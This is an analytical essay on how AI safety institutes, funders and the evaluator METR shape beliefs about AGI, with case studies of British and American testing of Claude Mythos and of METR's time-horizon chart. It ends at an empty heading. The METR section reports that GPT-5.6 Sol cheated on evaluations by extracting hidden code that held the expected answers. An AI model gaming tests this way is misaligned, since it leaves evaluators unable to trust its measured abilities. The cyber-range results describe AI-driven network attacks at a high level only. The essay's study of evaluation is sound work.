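# How AI safety institutes, think tanks and conferences shape what people believe about AGI

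## What gatekeeping means here, and who does it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a working definition, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but others define it differently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, speaks of systems that outperform humans at every economically valuable task, according to the technology researcher Shazeda Ahmed in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers from 2023 and early 2024, uses a still stricter standard for "human-level" AI, which must perform roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. People can therefore agree on what a system does and costs but disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, a system that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer but costs ten times as much might count towards AGI on the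 working definition, but would fail the strictest one.

Few people can examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Ministers, reporters and voters rely on people who have tested the models, surveyed the experts or read the papers, and someone has chosen those people. Gatekeeping is control over which people, tests, papers or claims the rest of us treat as authoritative.

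Gatekeeping does not imply bad faith. A driving examiner is a gatekeeper, and she makes the roads safer by failing people who cannot brake in time. A town committee redesigning a junction might accept evidence only from chartered traffic engineers. This rule keeps out cranks, but also parents who have watched children jump clear of cars there every morning, near misses that no accident record contains. The committee members may be scrupulous people applying a sensible rule. From outside, the examiner and the committee look much alike, since both turn people away and cite a standard. The only way to tell good gatekeeping from bad is to look at what has been excluded.

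Framing is choosing what to call a problem and which risks to name or leave out. The term "AI safety" is an example. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take its obvious meaning to cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but argue that people in the field use it differently and tend to describe their goal as averting catastrophe from future systems. A study of wrongful arrests caused by face recognition fits the obvious meaning, but the field usually classes such work as something else, perhaps "ethics", with other conferences and donors.

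### The gates

The earliest form of gatekeeping is control over access to unreleased models. The company that built a model decides who may test it before launch, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, and it can require secrecy. Outsiders without access can comment only on what the public already has.

The people who choose how an AI system is tested also decide what counts as progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do on average, from safety claims, which have to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone trying hard. For a safety claim, the 0.1% of cases that failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9%. The same model can do very well on one kind of test and look dangerous on the other, and a newspaper with room for one number will report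 only one of those results.

Peer review, in which other researchers check papers before publication, draws complaints from opposite directions. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what mainstream computer science venues will publish. Researchers who fear catastrophe have a similar complaint. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, academics long dismissed their subject as fringe, and these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Both complaints may be fair, but neither shows that the rejected papers were good.

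Invitations determine who takes part in a hearing or speaks at a summit. Grants and jobs work more slowly but probably have a deeper effect, because they determine who will be an expert in five years. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a grant-maker, describes the team's remit as, roughly, increasing the amount of talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes. The recipients it lists include training courses, career advisers and events.

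That grant-maker works for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Many of its staff and grantees have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Many EA donors fund work on AI risk. An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. A think tank is a research organisation outside government that aims to inform or change policy.

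### Experts as a political force

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values and ways of establishing knowledge, and who advise on policy. The standard historical case is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers, engineers and campaigners at large. He took from the literature five conditions under which such a network tends to persuade:

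1. The issue is uncertain, and people care about it.
2. The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
3. Respected numbers exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts arrive early, or while the matter is still technical.
5. They look credible, and they are more united than their rivals.

Belfield judged that AI experts met all five conditions, though he expected their window for influence to narrow as the subject became more political. The conditions don't include being right, so a network that met them all could persuade a government of something false, and one that was right could fail to persuade it if its members disagreed with each other.

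Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton define the group more narrowly in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They argue that a single "AI safety epistemic community" has formed from overlapping groups of people interested in EA, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and longtermism (the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). Their definition requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge but, unlike the older definition, does not require recognition by outsiders. Much of the criticism of this community is about whether its members deserve that recognition.

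The method is qualitative. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through a grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund. The team looked at the fund's grants and the job board of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers website. They then examined four settings where, in their account, the community forms its members and produces its knowledge.

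Newcomers enter through web forums and career advice. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and then notices that one community has guided every step. 80,000 Hours ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Ahmed objected on Overthink that AI safety stopped being neglected once the money arrived, but the advice to work on it continued.

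Forecasting gives the community dates and probabilities for events nobody has observed, and a figure is easier to repeat in a news story or briefing than the argument behind it. Prize competitions draw outsiders into answering a question the sponsor sets, for judges the sponsor appoints.

Research papers are the fourth site. Ahmed complains that much of the work is posted on forums without peer review, where people quickly build on one another's posts. Navaie examined the formal literature, using a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in keeping with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine properly discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small (the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%), and Navaie coded the papers alone while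 proposing a remedy for the fault he was looking for. Still, the result is consistent with Ahmed's complaint, and it comes from someone who wants alignment research to succeed.

The study's larger claim is that these practices reinforce one another, and that the spread of members through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI", in the words of the abstract that Princeton CITP published for a talk on the work. The study's account of how people join and what they read is stronger than its claim about influence, because a description of how a community recruits cannot establish what a government would have done without it. Later writers have not always distinguished recruitment from influence. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study when describing a culture that "drives much of today's research" and policymaking.

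By design, the study covers one community and does not explore parallel ones in depth, such as the "AI ethics" researchers who work on present harms. It therefore cannot show whether shared reading lists, friendly donors and in-house publishing are specific to AI safety or ordinary in any young field. The special issue hints that they are not unique to AI safety, since it also came from a close-knit group with its own way of getting published. Its editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers on power that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work in what one editor called a "supportive peer review process".

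The field's sources of funding have also changed. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum analysis of that funding, estimates that government spending overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes opened, and counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. If that is roughly right, the donor-led field that the team began to study in 2022 was already changing when their paper came out.

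### Four questions, and three grades of evidence

Comparing a government laboratory with a campaign group, or a group that warns of catastrophe with one that scoffs at it, takes the same questions for each:

1. Who controls entry?
2. Who pays and staffs the body?
3. What description of AGI gets through?
4. What shows an effect on policy or the public?

Most writing on the subject is strong on the second question and weak on the fourth. The evidence for claims of influence varies widely in quality, so it helps to grade it.

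The lowest grade is contact with decision-makers. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of the AI forums he hosted for Congress, asked each guest for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. So slang from online forums had reached the leadership of the Senate, though we don't know whether it changed any votes.

Adoption comes next, when an official text uses a body's wording. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points to a bipartisan Senate roadmap with a section headed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and reads it as a sign of the AI safety community's influence. It may be one, but the phrase isn't distinctive to any group, and senators could have picked it up from companies, constituents or films. Adoption is better evidence of influence when the borrowed wording is unusual, such as an odd definition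 copied exactly or a numerical threshold that only one group had proposed.

The highest grade is a decision that would have gone differently without the intervention. This is what people usually mean by influence, but nobody can observe it directly because the alternative never happened.

Researchers usually deal with that difficulty through process tracing. They write out each step by which A is supposed to have caused B, and look for documents, dates and testimony for each one. Belfield's account of Project Maven, an AI programme of the US Department of Defense, can serve as an example. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on the project. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The letter had to come before the decision to have caused it, and it did. Methodologists call this a hoop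 test. Passing it leaves the explanation possible but doesn't confirm it, since Google might have dropped the contract anyway because of bad press or a poor return. A "smoking gun" would be a memo from March that planned the renewal and another from May that cancelled it because staff were threatening to leave.

A document is stronger evidence of influence the more likely it would be to exist if the influence were real than if it were not. Suppose nine in ten ministers write a warm thank-you letter after a briefing that changed their minds, and eight in ten write one after a briefing that did not. A letter then raises the odds that the briefing changed the minister's mind by a factor of only nine to eight. Dated drafts showing that a clause changed the day after a meeting would be much stronger evidence, but officials seldom release them. The people who were at the meeting also have reasons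 to misrepresent what happened, since advocates benefit from exaggerating their role and officials from denying that anyone else had one.

### What a funder's name can tell you

A donor can tilt a debate without anyone lying, by funding honest researchers who already lean toward his view. Their reports will be sincere, but together they will favor that view. The recipients may not know this is happening. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching and thought of it as just a grant from somewhere. She also says that she and colleagues have seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to EA. When people do this, readers lose information they need to decide how closely to scrutinize the work.

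A funder's identity is a reason to check whether the funder had a say over publication, whether a stranger can rerun the analysis, and whether anyone with the opposite interest has reached the same result. It can't replace those checks, because a claim is true or false whoever paid for it. Rejecting all interested testimony would also leave almost nobody to speak about AGI, since the companies sell the product, the worried have donors who share their worry, and the critics have grants and reputations too. Belfield wrote about AI activism from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, as a member of the community whose successes he was listing. That is a good reason to look up the dates of the Google letter and the Google announcement, but if they are correct, his employer has no bearing on them.

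## Government testing institutes in London and Washington

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute so that their governments could test the most advanced models themselves instead of relying on the companies' claims. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Trump administration renamed it again in October 2026. Both test models that the public cannot yet use, and they need the companies' permission to do so.

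### Money and people

The British arrangement grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The three companies agreed to give government experts early access to new models, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian-language feature. Sunak argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework", and the government gave £100 million to a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute that autumn.

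The American institute started with more legal backing than the British one. President Biden's executive order invoked the Defense Production Act to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government, as Goldman (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. The institute survived, but from then on it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

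According to a Bloomberg opinion column carried by Mint in September 2026, AISI received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, while its American equivalent gets "just $10 million". The columnist gave no source for the sterling figures, which are best treated as approximate. They are compatible if the £240 million covers several years, since it would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* claimed that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", but gave no figure.

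The dollar figure has a clearer origin, but it is a maximum. Goldman reports that in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, alongside $55 million for NIST's wider work on AI research and measurement, some of which may support the same testing. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, has called CAISI underfunded compared with its peers abroad.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to the Bloomberg column. They came from AI safety organisations, universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut. The institute therefore recruits partly from the companies it tests and partly from the community of safety researchers that Ahmed and her colleagues described. Few other people know how to test a frontier model, so it would be hard to recruit elsewhere. But testers who used to work at a company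 know people there as well as where its models are likely to be weak, and testers who joined because they fear catastrophe have a view of the risks before they see any results.

### Dropping the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would concentrate on. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

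In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true if AISI had done little on bias anyway, in which case the government was mainly telling other people what not to expect from it. The institute would not investigate a complaint from someone wrongly refused a loan because of a biased model.

Washington followed on 3 June 2025, in a different tone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", in a statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He then gave CAISI tasks that largely concerned national security: cybersecurity, biosecurity, the misuse of chemicals, and hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems. The British and American lists of risks overlap heavily, but the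 administration also wanted CAISI to strengthen American competitiveness and guard against excessive regulation by foreign governments.

In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order applied the new term to whatever the law already counts as artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers use the same term for a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability and surpass even AGI. A report that CAISSI has tested a "super intelligence" could therefore refer to any AI system.

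### One evaluation, from access to publication

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, for example, before deployment. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

AISI needs a company's permission before it starts testing a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share one.

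AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the Bloomberg column. AISI did not say in either of its reports on Mythos on what terms Anthropic gave access, or whether the company could read a draft and object to it. Outsiders therefore know less about company review than about any other step. It would be reasonable to let a company correct factual errors or remove details useful to criminals, but not to let it veto an unwelcome conclusion. Readers of the Mythos reports cannot tell which of these rights, if any, Anthropic had.

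AISI then ran tests it had been building since 2023. A capture-the-flag challenge tests a narrow skill by having the model find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a mock network where the model has to link many such steps into a full attack, as a real intruder would.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but AISI cautioned that the failure showed little about its skill with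 industrial systems because it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers.

Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, a small sample that is compatible at the usual 95% level with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's staff had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. AISI cautioned that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

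AISI also stopped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, when performance was still improving. The tests therefore probably understate what a patient attacker with money could get out of the model, though they probably also overstate how well it would do against a company with a competent security team.

A month later AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance, because two equally able models would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

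The May report was mainly about how fast models are improving. AISI tracks this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI wrote that it was "unclear" whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

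AISI had good reason to be careful. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so the tests could not show how much more it could do. AISI had also capped these tasks at 2.5 million tokens each, because without the cap the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Experts had timed themselves on just over a third of the tasks, and the other durations were estimates. The trend did have support, since leaving out any single model kept the pre-Mythos estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, had data implying a similar pace for software tasks.

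The last step is deciding what to publish. Neither report mentions AGI, and AISI wrote in May that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold of capability. Both reports cover only cyber-attacks. AISI's remit also includes chemical and biological weapons, but it did not say whether it had tested Mythos for those. Readers cannot tell whether it ran no such tests, found nothing of interest, or found something too dangerous to publish.

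The Mythos reports were at least prompt and detailed. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models and seldom published the results or revealed whether companies had acted on them, according to ПульсХаб. (That feature is careless with dates, since it has the American institute signing agreements three months before it existed.)

### What reached the press

Several outlets reported AISI's main caveat prominently. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* mentioned the weak defences in its headline and noted the absence of defenders in its opening summary. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, opened with AISI's doubt and wrote that the jury was "still out".

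Other headlines were less precise. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a word that does not appear in AISI's April report. The headline of BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* ends in "Before" but gives no date. AISI had written that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025, a year earlier, and at least one other model had completed one since. Without the date, a year of progress looks like a single leap. The article did quote AISI's warning about weak targets. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that "all" meant two.

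The British government also simplified the May report when it announced a partnership between AISI and Australia's new institute later that month. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* said that AI's cyber abilities were "advancing faster than ever before". AISI had found faster progress, but the announcement left out its uncertainty about whether the latest jump would last.

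Readers can also mistake a caveat for reassurance. In *That Mythos moment*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood said the evaluation had confirmed part of Anthropic's account and "debunked extreme fears". But AISI had reported that it did not know how the model would perform against a well-defended network, so the evaluation had not ruled those fears out.

### Political control in Washington

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In September 2025 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a task that suited its new remit. CAISI found that the models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Lutnick presented this as a victory for American AI.

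The measurements may well be sound. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make them run, so other people can repeat the tests. But CAISI's choice to test DeepSeek followed the administration's priorities. The choice was also comfortable for CAISI, which needed nothing from DeepSeek and relies on American companies that could only gain from the comparison.

The following spring, Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, took charge of CAISI and lost the job within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Goldman notes that the administration had already labelled Anthropic a national security threat, after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Burns's old employer may have counted against him, though the officials did not give that as the reason. Chris Fall, an Energy Department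 official from Trump's first term, replaced him.

Trump had spent a year dismantling Biden's safety measures, but Mythos, a model that could hunt for flaws in government systems, alarmed his officials. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The same week, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

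The announcement was soon taken down. One unnamed person told Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) that CAISI had been told to remove it while the White House worked out its own order. The executive order that followed did not mention CAISI. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and to design a voluntary scheme under which companies would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

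Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether the centre's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment.

By October there was some evidence for both of Cohen's possibilities. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and none of the four leaders listed in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* came from CAISSI. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser and its cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI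 testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the story. CAISSI still had a role in testing models before deployment.

If the move goes ahead, the people who test the models will report directly to the people who decide what to do about them. London made a similar change in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the technology department and moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A short reporting line helps test results reach decision-makers, but it also makes it easier for a politician to hold back inconvenient ones.

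### Access by permission

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, which showed how much the institute relied on developers' goodwill. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received the model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

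On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

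Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

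Critics of voluntary access think it compromises the testing. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security non-profit, told Goldman he feared that "the foxes might be asked to guard the chicken house". An institute that needs to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and this would be hard to detect because it would mean skipping a test or leaving out a sentence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, worries more about the government, and told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool". Neither critic pointed to a case of an institute softening a finding.

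A company might also want an alarming report rather than a softened one. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous to release, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI's alarming results supported Anthropic's account of its own product. That doesn't make them less accurate, but it does mean they don't prove AISI's independence. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that AI companies have good reasons to raise alarms and also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He argued that the government should therefore be able to check their claims.

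Defenders of the arrangement reply that no other public body sees the models. That is true within Britain, but America's CAISI also sees them, and the European Union's AI Office has a legal power to evaluate models on the European market and can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Without access, Britain's AI Security Institute could still test models that anyone can download, but it has found that on cyber tasks the best recent ones perform like closed models from four to seven months earlier. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a government that tested only downloadable models would see horizons between about a third and a little over half as long as those of the best closed models.

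I think that is too much to give up for the sake of purity. The better remedy is to publish the terms of access, including any right a company has to see or change a draft. A law compelling companies to share models would help if a company were reluctant, but it would help less with the problem in September, when the obstacle was a request from the American government to American companies.

### Influence abroad and at home

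AISI also has influence through other countries' institutes. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, governments agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Japan, France, Canada, South Korea and the EU. Members compare methods and run joint exercises, such as one in July 2025 on testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, but the network has no power over companies. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had, and AISI took over as coordinator. AISI also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence.

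Several of these institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which probably spreads British ways of setting up and scoring tests more effectively than any communiqué. The Mythos evaluation also attracted attention. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that "many other countries" wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She was praising her own department, and other countries' interest is evidence of contact rather than influence, though Australia did sign its agreement a month later.

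At home, AISI has moved from supplying data towards giving advice. When it published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, it took care not to present the findings as policy recommendations, as Computer Weekly noted in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Less than a year later, AISI's directors told the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

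Burnham read that sentence, including its expression of doubt, to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Another account published that day, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), omits the doubt and presents the words as Burnham's own. The 10 Downing Street press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, quotes him as saying without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

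A prime minister quoting an institute word for word is good evidence of adoption but weaker evidence that the letter changed his mind. Burnham had called for a single set of global principles on AI in September, two months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused that. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI the day after the letter was dated, but one day is short notice for setting up a committee. Earlier, private advice from AISI is a likelier cause, though nobody outside the government can date it.

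## METR and the time-horizon chart

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed the time horizon in March 2025, more than a year before AISI used one to track Mythos. Its chart plotted the length of the tasks AI models could complete against the models' release dates. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On its fundraising page, *Why donate?*, METR calls this research "central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". METR has an interest in saying so, but the claim is fair, because Epoch AI republishes the figures and forecasts such as *AI 2027* build on them.

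### How METR computes a horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete self-contained computer tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one slow worker. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times its own staff took when checking the task.

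A model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. METR plots its success rate against human time on a logarithmic scale, so that equal distances along the axis are equal numbers of doublings, and fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

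*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*))

where METR chooses *a* and *b* to match the results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, so log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and has nothing to do with how long the model runs. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people.

The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls as tasks get longer, and the flatter the curve, the larger the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. That gap is about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by roughly a third.

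The choice of success rate also explains why two testers can publish very different numbers for the same model. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, using an 80% success rate and only cyber tasks. METR gave it about two hours, using a 50% success rate and a broader set of tasks.

### Where the measurements run out

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228, 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Its *February 2026 progress report* called the new set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models already succeeded at almost every task in it. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

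METR (2026) reported a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June: the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes put it above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

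METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That was probably the best guess available, but a trend is poor evidence of whether a particular model has departed from it, and detecting such departures is one of the main reasons to test models.

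Differences in the growth rate also compound quickly. METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. METR printed no margin of error for the second figure. Suppose the best model today has a horizon of 12 hours. After a year, its horizon would be about 210 hours at the faster rate, or roughly five working weeks, and about 44 hours at the slower rate, or a little over one working week. Both are far above 16 hours, so METR could not tell with its current tasks which forecast had come true.

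### How the caveats drop out

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained soon after the chart appeared that many people had taken it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The newsletter defined AGI as AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote ones. METR had not measured this ability, and the newsletter argued that, on AGI, the study mainly provided evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

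Descriptions of the chart can easily omit or obscure the 50% condition. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* said the length of tasks AI systems could complete had doubled every seven months, without giving the success rate. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* states the condition under its version of the chart, but then describes the chart as showing the work AI can complete "reliably", even though a 50% success rate means failing half the time.

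Even specialists sometimes misdescribe time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method correctly but also describes a model's score as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. With a curve like that of Claude Opus 4.5, it would have about a 40% chance at a task twice as long.

Most of these errors make the models look better, but some do the opposite. The Decoder wrote that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", when METR then had 170 tasks, 14 of which were estimated to take eight hours or more. Some coverage was careful. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* both put the problem in the headline. METR probably helped by publishing three contradictory numbers, since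 a reporter could hardly print just one.

AISI now measures cyber skills by time horizon too, which is the clearest sign that the chart has reached government. In Washington, the evidence mostly shows that METR has had contact with the federal government. METR lists five responses to federal consultations, but it sent four before 2025 and the fifth in the month it published the chart. In September 2026, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents. None of this shows that the chart changed a law or a vote.

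### Objections to the method

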